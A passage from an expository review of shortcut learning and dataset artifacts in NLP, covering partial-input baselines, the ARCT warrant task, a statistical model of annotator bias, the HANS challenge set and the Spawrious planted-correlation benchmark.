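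Deleting examples whose labels can be guessed from a cue can also create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues note that if someone removes every contradiction containing "no", the word will then occur mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses. They suggest balancing the cues across labels instead.

### Choosing between two warrants

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task can be balanced more thoroughly than most datasets. Each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, which are unstated assumptions that might connect the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong warrant, that all other search engines redirect to Google, would support the opposite claim.

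A simple language model that chose between the warrants by their wording scored about 50% on the test set. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the task, took the early results as a sign that it could not be solved from word occurrence alone. But in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned BERT on the task's 1,210 training items, and the best of 20 runs reached 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. With the claims and reasons removed, BERT's best run still reached 71%.

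Niven and Kao measured each word's coverage, the share of items in which exactly one of the two warrants contains the word, and its productivity, how often that warrant is the correct one. The strongest single-word cue, "not", had 64% coverage and 61% productivity over the whole dataset, but 77% coverage and 52% productivity in the test set. Someone who picked the warrant with "not" whenever only one contained it, and guessed otherwise, would score 0.77 × 52% + 0.23 × 50%, or about 52%, on the test set. BERT must therefore have used other cues too. Niven and Kao found that "is", "do", "are" and phrases such as "will not" also predicted the answer, and that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did.

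"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" argues that cues explain all of BERT's 77% accuracy, because adding the reasons raised the best warrant-only score by four points and adding the claims raised it by two. This argument is not convincing, because it compares the luckiest runs of different setups, and a model that understood some of the arguments would also gain from seeing the reasons and claims.

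The balanced test set is much better evidence. It contains every original item plus a copy with the claim negated and the other warrant marked correct. Any rule that ignores the claim gets exactly one item of each pair right, for a score of 50%. BERT, trained on unbalanced data, averaged 50% and never exceeded 53%, so it could not match warrants to claims.

### A model of biased writing

Gardner and colleagues also analysed how human habits break their competency condition, which requires that no single word predict the label. They claim to describe only the typical outcome, not the psychology of annotators.

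Suppose that there are two labels, and that an annotator begins by imagining an example from a perfectly balanced distribution. If the example contains feature xᵢ and has the label 0, the annotator rejects it with probability r and imagines another. Someone who finds "amazing" odd in a negative review would reject many such reviews. Let f be the proportion of imagined examples that contain the feature. Half of these have each label, so a single attempt produces

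- an accepted example with the feature and label 1 with probability f/2
- an accepted example with the feature and label 0 with probability (f/2)(1 − r)

After a rejection, the annotator starts again with the same odds, so repeated attempts raise both probabilities by the same factor, and their ratio stays the same. Among the examples in the finished dataset that contain the feature, the proportion with label 1 is therefore

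p(y = 1 | xᵢ) = (f/2) / [(f/2) + (f/2)(1 − r)] = 1/(2 − r)

This is 0.5 with no bias, 0.667 when r is 0.5, and 1 when the annotator rejects every such example. The frequency f cancels out, so the same bias skews rare and common words equally.

In a real dataset, even an unbiased word will rarely split exactly evenly. To test whether a deviation is more than chance, Gardner and colleagues compute

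z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p̂ is the observed proportion, n is the number of examples with the feature, and p₀ is the proportion expected without bias, here 0.5. Someone who tests thousands of words will find some large values by luck, so they apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For an error rate of 1% and 28,000 words, z must be about 5. When r is 0.5, the expected results are:

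| Examples with the word (n) | Expected proportion with label 1 | Standard deviation of that proportion | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.667 | 0.047 | 3.3 |
| 400 | 0.667 | 0.024 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.667 | 0.005 | 33.3 |

The standard deviations come from the binomial variance, p(1 − p)/n, which is (1 − r)/((2 − r)²n) in this model. Gardner and colleagues mistakenly square the fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)², which would make the standard deviation at r = 0.5 less than half its true size. The error does not affect the test because the test uses the variance expected without bias.

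The same habit produces a bias that is not statistically significant at 100 examples but clearly is at 400. Collecting more data from the same process makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't change its size, since the proportion stays at 0.667. When Gardner and colleagues write that larger datasets are more likely to have artifacts, they mean statistically detectable deviations. With 10,000 examples, even r = 0.1 is detectable, though the proportion is only 0.526. Counts of significant words are therefore a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes, and a rare word that falls short of significance may still be badly skewed.

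Hiring more annotators helps if their habits differ, because one person's preferences can then offset another's. It doesn't help with habits they share, such as those they pick up from an example in the instructions.

### Small skews in common words

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to all 28,000 word types in SNLI, with p₀ = 1/3 because there are three labels. They found many more deviations than a ranking by PMI would suggest. PMI highlights words such as "nobody", which nearly always occur with one label. The z-test also detects slight skews in very common words, flagging a word that occurs 10,000 times if one label accounts for about 36% of its occurrences instead of 33%. The words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose. The top word for entailment was "there".

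The test assumes that occurrences are independent. They aren't fully independent in SNLI, because each worker wrote many hypotheses and a few workers reused whole sentences. Some of the z-values are therefore probably too high.

To test whether a model had learned these skews, Gardner and colleagues used ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. They gave it single words, each once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probabilities it assigned to a label. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The label's average probability was higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction.

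These shifts show that the model learned associations with individual words, including words that are not decisive by themselves. They do not show how much these associations affect its predictions on ordinary sentences. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural. A model could rely on "for" when it is the only input but largely ignore it when given a premise and a full hypothesis.

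### Newer benchmarks

In 2019, after Niven and Kao's result, The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* proposed that the creators of every new dataset test it with incomplete, shuffled and randomly altered inputs. Later benchmarks still contain cues that such tests could reveal.

Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for large language models, covering subjects such as legal, causal and moral reasoning. They trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the words and word pairs in each prompt or on summary measures such as readability. The classifiers received features of the whole prompt, so this is not a partial-input test in the strict sense, but they had almost no information about word order. Pacchiardi and colleagues report Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for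 a perfect score:

κ = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

κ exceeded 0.2 on 9 of the 19 benchmarks. It exceeded 0.6 on Corporate Lobbying, a legal task with two answers (80% accuracy), and on SpaceNLI, an NLI dataset about spatial relations (73% accuracy). It was close to zero or negative on some others.

Pacchiardi and colleagues checked whether 44 language models did better on the questions that simple classifiers got right. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better, but the statistical evidence was moderate. Those questions may also just be easier, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

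For ordinary multiple-choice questions, the natural partial input is the list of answer options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the options alone, and it scored well above chance on held-out questions from popular benchmarks. Here too, a model can succeed without relying on a spurious cue. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the missing question is about recycling. *BenchMarker* therefore asks models to guess the question too, and flags an item only if they choose the right answer but guess the wrong question.

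Benchmarks for AI agents have similar problems. When an agent fails at a task with many steps, developers may ask another model to find the step that caused the failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on the data they used. In most failures in their own collection, the agent gave up, and the labelling convention marks the point where it did so, usually near the end. Replaying the run confirmed a decisive error in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

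*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied a benchmark whose creators had inserted errors into agents' runs. A word-based classifier that scored each step separately found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent. For another agent, it found the faulty step in 95% of 3,276 runs using only the agent's written reasoning. GPT-4.1, given the whole run, found the faulty step in 59% of the first agent's runs.

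### Whether models use the available cues

Gururangan and colleagues divided each NLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three standard models trained on full pairs scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on its hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is consistent with this conclusion, but hard examples may be difficult for other reasons, and a model that used only the classifier's cues would have got nearly all the hard examples wrong.

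Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models trained on full pairs ignore the premise. RoBERTa scored 70% on SNLI when trained on hypotheses alone and 91% when trained on full pairs. They then chose 300 examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had answered correctly, and rewrote only the premises, by hand, to change the correct label. The full-pair RoBERTa got about 73% of the rewritten examples right, so it usually followed the premise when it conflicted with cues in the hypothesis. The word-based model got 16%. RoBERTa did worst, at 42%, when the label changed from neutral to entailment, so the cues still had some influence.

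In *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, Huang and Zhu (2021) trained models on full pairs and removed the premises only at test time. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 45.7% on SNLI, and to 36.7% on MNLI, which is close to chance. BERT was evidently not answering from the hypothesis alone, although an input without a premise is also unfamiliar and could disrupt a model for other reasons. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks than Srikanth and Rudinger did and found that models trained on full inputs sometimes rely on partial-input cues, depending on the task and dataset.

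A low partial-input score doesn't guarantee that a dataset is free of spurious correlations. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Neither word alone identified the label, but the two together did, so a full-input model could score 100% by decoding them, while the partial-input baselines did not detect the pattern. Word overlap is a naturally occurring cue of this kind, because measuring it requires both sentences.

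The result also depends on which classifier researchers use. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two large language models scored below chance with only the hypothesis, and treats this as evidence that the data lack simple artifacts. But a model that was not trained on a dataset's hypotheses could not have learned their particular cues, and it may reasonably answer "neutral" when there is no premise.

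Xu and Gao tested whether judges use a cue that is available in a benchmark. In the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the faulty step because of how the benchmark's creators had inserted the error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao then filled the later steps with relevant reasoning and left the error where it was. After this change, GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Four judges that had been near-perfect after fine-tuning on the benchmark's labels lost between 31 and 99 points.

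## The HANS challenge set of McCoy et al. (2019)

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether NLI models use word overlap as a shortcut, which a hypothesis-only baseline cannot reveal. HANS is a challenge set, a test set on which a particular shortcut gives known wrong answers. It contains 30,000 pairs of short sentences, and in every pair the hypothesis uses only words from the premise.

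### Three heuristics and their record in MNLI

HANS targets three rules. The lexical overlap heuristic assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. The subsequence heuristic assumes that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. The constituent heuristic assumes that a premise entails any of its constituents, which are the phrases and clauses that form complete branches of its grammatical tree. Each rule works on some pairs and fails on others:

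| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The banker near the judge saw the actor. | The banker saw the actor. | Yes |
| Lexical overlap | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | No |
| Subsequence | The artist and the student called the judge. | The student called the judge. | Yes |
| Subsequence | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | No |
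| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. | The actor slept. | Yes |
| Constituent | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | No |

McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn these rules because MNLI contains few counterexamples to them. In the counts below, each row includes the pairs in the rows beneath it.

| Heuristic | Training pairs that support it | Training pairs that contradict it | How often "entailment" is right |
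|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Many of the exceptions are weak evidence against the overlap rule. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by adding a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears. The other 128 are pairs such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", where the first does not entail the second. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* reports a higher count of 727 exceptions, presumably because it uses a different method of matching words.

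### Building the test pairs

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates that produce entailed pairs and five that produce pairs that are not entailed. Each of the 30 templates supplies 1,000 pairs. One of the subsequence templates has the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" and the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. It yields "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". The heuristics are nested, so to keep the test categories separate, the lexical overlap pairs exclude hypotheses that are an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the subsequence pairs exclude hypotheses that are constituents of the premise.

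Templates made it possible to control for plausibility. If the premise were "The student read the book", a model could reject "The book read the student" just because books don't read. McCoy and colleagues therefore used nouns that are plausible subjects and objects of the verbs, mostly people such as doctors, lawyers and actors who see, call or advise one another.

They also controlled for knowledge of verbs. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly learn this if its training data only used "believed" with a noun as its object. They therefore chose only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction the test requires.

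McCoy et al. trained four models on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words between the two sentences without using word order. ESIM reads each sentence as a sequence, and SPINN combines words into phrases by following a grammatical tree. The fourth model was the smaller version of BERT.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, instead of MNLI's three, because contradiction and neutral were often hard to tell apart in its sentence pairs. For example, if the premise says that the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests "neutral", but a reader would normally assume that the actor did not, which suggests "contradiction". McCoy and colleagues took each model's highest-scoring label and counted both "contradiction" and "neutral" as non-entailment. The results changed little when they instead added the two labels' scores together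 or merged the labels before training.

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) point out in *Generalization in NLI* that this mapping favours non-entailment, since two of the three labels count towards it. A model that picked among the three labels at random would be right on about 67% of the non-entailed pairs, so the mapping does not explain the models' failures.

### Results for models and people

All four models came close to 100% where the heuristics give the right answer and close to zero where they don't (accuracy in %):

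| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT scored 39% on conjunctions, where it had to recognise that "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0% when the subject and object changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It was right about half the time when judging whether a sentence entailed a clause introduced by a word such as "if" or "unless", but never when judging whether it entailed the main clause.

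The 39% overstates BERT's ability to reject invalid inferences, because some of it comes from a general tendency to answer "entailment" less often when the premise contains a conjunction. On overlap pairs with conjunctions, BERT answered "entailment" for only 77% of the valid inferences, compared with 61% of the invalid ones.

People's errors followed a different pattern. McCoy and colleagues collected judgements from 200 crowdworkers and kept the 95 who answered ten simple control questions correctly. Those 95 averaged 76% accuracy, well below the 92% that an earlier study had measured for crowdworkers on MNLI. Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97%. The crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and on the others (77%), so they were not accepting every hypothesis that reused the premise's words.

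An even average could still hide some human reliance on similar rules in particular constructions. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin. Some of the subsequence templates are modelled on such sentences. The difference between a doctor visiting a lawyer and a lawyer visiting a doctor is much easier to see.

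### Training on pairs like those in HANS

McCoy and colleagues next added 30,000 new pairs from the same 30 templates to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored 100% in all six categories of HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI stayed at about 84%. ESIM did almost as well. DA still scored only 26% on overlap pairs that are not entailed, as expected of a model that cannot represent word order. Both DA and SPINN lost accuracy on MNLI.

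BERT might have simply memorised the templates. To check, the researchers ran five further experiments, each time leaving six of the 30 templates out of the added data and testing on those six. In several cases they withheld the entailed and non-entailed versions of a construction together, which makes it possible to see whether BERT had learned to tell them apart. "Before" refers to BERT trained on MNLI alone (accuracy in %):

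| Withheld construction | Entailed: before | Entailed: after | Not entailed: before | Not entailed: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase in an overlap pair | 100 | 100 | 25 | 97 |
| Relative clause in an overlap pair | 99 | 100 | 18 | 84 |
| Adverb ("certainly" or "probably") | 100 | 96 | 8 | 84 |
| Clause after a verb ("remembered that" or "said that") | 99 | 43 | 22 | 98 |
| Clause after "because" or "unless" | 100 | 3 | 50 | 100 |
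| Main clause after an "although" or "unless" clause | 100 | 97 | 0 | 17 |

In the first three rows, BERT clearly learned something general. Although it had never seen the adverb templates, it mostly accepted hypotheses such as "The lawyers advised the manager" after "certainly" and rejected them after "probably". In the fifth row, BERT showed no such understanding and went from accepting most of the clauses to rejecting nearly all of them, including "The banker ran" when the premise began "Because the banker ran".

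When the added training data included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. The model had apparently learned a new shortcut in which passive premises never entail their hypotheses.

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on an older dataset of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog, in which the premise and hypothesis share all their words but the vocabulary differs from that of HANS. Training with the added pairs raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed comparisons from 28% to 73% when they were short, but only from 26% to 33% when they were long. HANS sentences are mostly short, so the training may have reduced BERT's reliance on word overlap only for sentences of about that length.

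### Data, architecture or pretraining

The models' failures seem to come partly from their architecture and partly from their training data. SPINN and ESIM trained on the same pairs, but SPINN did better on subsequences and constituents, so MNLI must contain some evidence against the heuristics, and SPINN's tree structure must have helped it use that evidence. Earlier tests had shown that BERT is good at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed for the swapped pairs, but that training on MNLI had not taught it how to apply that knowledge. They could not rule out that BERT's advantage over the other models came from pretraining.

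Chance also has a large effect on HANS scores, which one set of results per model cannot show. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the new final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On overlap pairs that are not entailed, their scores ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. On pairs with swapped subjects and objects, they ranged from 0% to 66%.

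The BERT in the first HANS paper, which scored 16% and 0%, was therefore somewhat worse than average. Other categories varied much less. No copy scored above 4% on passives, or above 14% on subsequence pairs that are not entailed. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can end at many different points that fit MNLI about equally well, and that small random differences determine which one a model reaches. Repeating the pretraining adds to the variation. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), two fine-tuned models agreed on 88% of the non-entailed HANS pairs if they shared a pretrained BERT, and on 82% if they did not.

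Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tested the explanation that blames the data. They took a hypothesis from MNLI, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", used it as a premise, and swapped its subject and object to make a hypothesis that it does not entail. If BERT already represents who does what to whom, a few such pairs should teach it that this matters for NLI, and the benefit should spread to other constructions. If it lacks the representation, it should need many examples of each construction. The results on non-entailed HANS pairs support the first explanation for some constructions and the second for others (accuracy in %):

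| HANS pairs that are not entailed | No added pairs | 101 added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrase in an overlap pair | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| Relative clause in an overlap pair | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| Passive | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| All subsequence pairs | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| All constituent pairs | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |

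Adding swapped pairs amounting to about 0.1% of MNLI was enough to eliminate BERT's errors on such pairs. It also helped with relative clauses, which the added pairs were not designed to teach, but did little for passives. Min and colleagues suggest that pretraining may not teach BERT to represent passives well enough for so few examples to help.

With 1,215 added pairs, accuracy on all non-entailed overlap pairs rose from 28% to 73%, but accuracy on entailed ones fell from 96% to 77%. The average of the two rose from 62% to 75%, a much smaller gain than on the non-entailed pairs alone.

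*An Empirical Study*, which lowered accuracy on HANS by removing MNLI's own counterexamples, also notes that 85% of those 727 counterexamples are of the lexical overlap kind. McCoy and colleagues' counts imply a similar imbalance. Subtracting the nested categories from one another leaves 189 counterexamples for lexical overlap alone, 14 for subsequences and 58 for constituents. BERT's mean accuracy over the 100 runs on the matching non-entailed pairs followed the same ranking, at 28%, 5% and 13%. One would expect this if BERT learns each kind of exception from the few examples it gets, but three categories are too few to prove much, and they also differ in grammatical difficulty.

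Counterexamples also take longer to learn. In *An Empirical Study*, BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes over the training data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, note that fine-tuning for more than ten passes significantly improves HANS scores. With the usual three passes, their BERT models scored 52% on HANS overall and labelled about 95% of the pairs "entailment".

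Higher scores on the failing pairs do not always mean better understanding, however. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, compared models after one pass and after six on the overlap part of HANS. The accuracies below are medians over six runs, in %, and the last column averages the two before it:

| Model | Passes | Entailed | Not entailed | Average |
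|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version | 1 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 |
| BERT, smaller version | 6 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT, larger version | 1 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59.4 |
| BERT, larger version | 6 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 1 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 6 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 |

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap by the gap in accuracy between the two labels. For the smaller BERT, this gap shrank from 94 points to 19, but average accuracy hardly changed. After six passes, the model answered "entailment" less often but was not much better at telling when that answer was correct. It seems to need more passes than that, since the same size of BERT averaged 76% on the overlap pairs in *An Empirical Study*, which allowed up to 20.

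Larger models and more pretraining helped much more reliably. In *An Empirical Study*, a BERT with no pretraining scored 49.9% on HANS, no better than chance, while the larger RoBERTa, pretrained on about ten times as much text as BERT, scored 77%. Bhargava and colleagues found that versions of BERT smaller than the standard one stayed near chance however well they did on MNLI. The published HANS scores they collected for standard BERT ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%. Their own implementation averaged 69% over 16 runs with the same architecture, so a difference of a few points between two papers may be due to the software alone.

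Fine-tuning on MNLI can even make a model worse at the non-entailed HANS pairs. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021) studied models that do NLI by filling in a blank, which lets them attempt the task before any fine-tuning. It reports that accuracy on these pairs dropped as soon as fine-tuning began and did not recover with more steps. In one setup, accuracy on all of HANS was about 62% without fine-tuning and below 55% after fine-tuning on 512 examples.

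The training data seem to be the main cause of the failures on HANS. Adding a few hundred training pairs, or removing counterexamples, changed the results drastically even though the model stayed the same. Architecture and pretraining affect how much a model can learn from a few counterexamples, and random variation between runs affects whether a particular copy learns from them.

### Objections to HANS

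HANS sentences are repetitive and short, averaging about nine words, and a few are very odd. People rarely write "The senators paid in the office danced," for example. A model might fail on such sentences because they are unfamiliar. The verb controls and the linguists' 97% only partly answer this objection, because a sentence that seems ordinary to a linguist may still be unlike the model's training data.

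Better evidence comes from PAWS, a set of real Quora questions and edited versions of them. The task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. One pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller RoBERTa for one pass on ordinary Quora questions. On PAWS, it correctly labelled 94% of the true paraphrases but only 9% of the other pairs. So the same kind of error occurs in a different task and without HANS's templates.

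The templates are a more serious problem for anyone trying to show an improvement, because a model that scores well on HANS after training on similar pairs may have learned little beyond the templates. *An Empirical Study* trained models directly on HANS pairs, and all of them quickly reached 100%. On PAWS, the same models had difficulty reaching about 90%, even with nearly 12,000 training examples. The paper's conclusion warns that semi-manual challenge sets often cover only one type of shift in the data.

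Another objection is that the heuristics fail only on pairs labelled non-entailment, and that overlap is complete in every pair. HANS alone therefore cannot distinguish a model that responds to overlap from one that answers "entailment" whenever it is unsure. Bhargava and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. They took MNLI pairs that were hard for BERT and inserted stray characters into 30% of the content words, which reduces the overlap a model can detect. BERT's accuracy rose by 18 points on entailed pairs and fell by 29 points on contradictions, so it shifted towards "entailment" despite the reduced overlap.

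Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because the preference reverses when overlap is low. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) sorted NLI pairs into seven groups by overlap. With complete overlap, BERT and RoBERTa were nearly perfect on entailed pairs and poor on non-entailed pairs. With less than 20% overlap, BERT scored 55.5% on entailed pairs and 96.7% on non-entailed pairs, so it was biased towards non-entailment. HANS cannot reveal this second bias because it has no pairs with low overlap. The study also found no notable bias for overlap between 80% and 100%, which suggests that the models treat complete overlap as a special case. Showing that overlap itself changes the answer requires editing a pair to vary its overlap while keeping the correct label the same.

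In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) counts HANS among the results that rightly exposed how brittle widely used models were, but warns against presenting the failures of older models as limits of current ones. None of the ten analysis papers he looked at from a 2021 conference had studied a model released after the summer of 2019. His warning also applies to how people cite HANS. The larger RoBERTa, released in 2019, already scored 92% on the non-entailed overlap pairs in Bandel and colleagues' test, and GPT-4o, prompted without fine-tuning, scored 82% on all of HANS in a test by Min, Yang and Wein.

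The original result still holds for the models it described. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of methods for finding shortcuts, trained the smaller BERT on MNLI in the standard way and measured accuracy of 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs.

### Behaviour and mechanism

McCoy and colleagues describe the models' behaviour as consistent with the heuristics. A challenge set cannot support a stronger claim about how a model computes its answers, because different computations can give the same ones. For example, a model might apply one overlap rule to everything, apply three separate rules, or work out the grammar correctly and then give it too little weight. A challenge set can still refute the claim that a model has mastered the constructions it tests.

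Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, looked for the computation by pruning a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI. They switched off as many attention heads as they could while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. Attention heads are the units that let the representation of one word draw on other words. They repeated the search 12 times at each level of pruning.

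With half of the parts removed, the pruned versions stayed within about three points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on one kind of HANS pair ranged from 4% to 50%. With 70% removed, they still scored about 75% on MNLI but failed almost completely on the HANS pairs. Nine attention heads remained in every version, and four of them mainly connected words that occur in both sentences. These nine were in place before the model began to improve on HANS during fine-tuning.

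Although these heads contribute to the heuristic, removing them from the full model sharply reduced its accuracy on HANS. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model first learns to detect simple features such as repeated words, and later adds other heads that use those features to recognise the exceptions. The same overlap detectors therefore contribute to both right and wrong answers on HANS.

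## Experiments with planted correlations, from Lynch et al. (2023) to text

The models that failed on HANS had learned from correlations already present in MNLI, where word overlap is mixed with other patterns that annotators introduced. For a cleaner test, an experimenter can plant a correlation by choosing a feature that is irrelevant to the task and making it agree with the label in a known share of the training examples, then break or reverse the link in the test data. The experimenter then knows in advance which feature is spurious and can vary the strength of the correlation while holding the task fixed.

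Joshi and colleagues put a double exclamation mark in 25% of MNLI's examples (the cue's prevalence) and made 90% of those examples neutral (its strength). About a third of MNLI's pairs are neutral, so roughly two-thirds of the neutral pairs must contain the mark. Only about 14% of the pairs without the mark are neutral, so a model can also learn from its absence.

### How Spawrious works

Lynch and colleagues built Spawrious because the older image benchmarks had become too easy. On one of them, a set of landbirds and waterbirds, the training method Group DRO already scored 90.5% on the group of images where it did worst.

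In Spawrious, a classifier must recognise four breeds of dog (bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis) against six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). Lynch and colleagues generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into an image. They wrote the descriptions by filling in a template with a breed, location, fur colour, pose and time of day. A second model captioned each picture, and they discarded pictures whose captions lacked keywords such as "dog". The dataset has 152,064 images, with equal numbers of each breed, so the common remedy of rebalancing the labels cannot help.

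The benchmark has two types of correlation. In a one-to-one correlation, each breed has its own typical background. Let C be the breed, S the background, and 1[·] a variable that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For every breed cᵢ and its typical background sᵢ,

corr_train(1[S = sᵢ], 1[C = cᵢ]) > 0 and corr_test(1[S = sᵢ], 1[C = cᵢ]) < 0

The hard version of this challenge uses the following backgrounds:

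| Breed | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 97% jungle, 3% beach | 87% jungle, 13% beach | Mountain |
| Dachshund | 97% mountain, 3% beach | 87% mountain, 13% beach | Snow |
| Labrador | 97% snow, 3% beach | 87% snow, 13% beach | Desert |
| Corgi | 97% desert, 3% beach | 87% desert, 13% beach | Jungle |

The difference between 97% and 87% is deliberate, because a training method that compares the two environments could detect that the link between jungle and bulldogs varies in strength and treat it as unreliable. The beach pictures are also counterexamples of a kind, since all four breeds appear in them equally often.

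In a many-to-many correlation, a group of breeds shares a group of backgrounds. Lynch and colleagues split the breeds into groups C₁ and C₂ and the backgrounds into S₁ and S₂, and require for both values of j that

corr_train(1[S ∈ Sⱼ], 1[C ∈ Cⱼ]) = 1 and corr_test(1[S ∈ Sⱼ], 1[C ∈ Cⱼ]) = −1

They compare this to two groups of animals that swap territories between summer and winter. The medium version works like this:

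| Breed | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Desert | Mountain | Dirt or jungle |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Desert | Dirt or jungle |
| Labrador | Dirt | Jungle | Desert or mountain |
| Corgi | Jungle | Dirt | Desert or mountain |

Here the training data contain no exceptions to the correlation between groups of breeds and groups of backgrounds. Desert pictures show bulldogs in one environment and dachshunds in the other, so comparing environments reveals that desert does not mean bulldog. But neither environment has a desert picture of a labrador or a corgi. A method that looks for correlations that change between environments therefore has no basis for rejecting the rule that desert means bulldog or dachshund.

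### What the image classifiers learned

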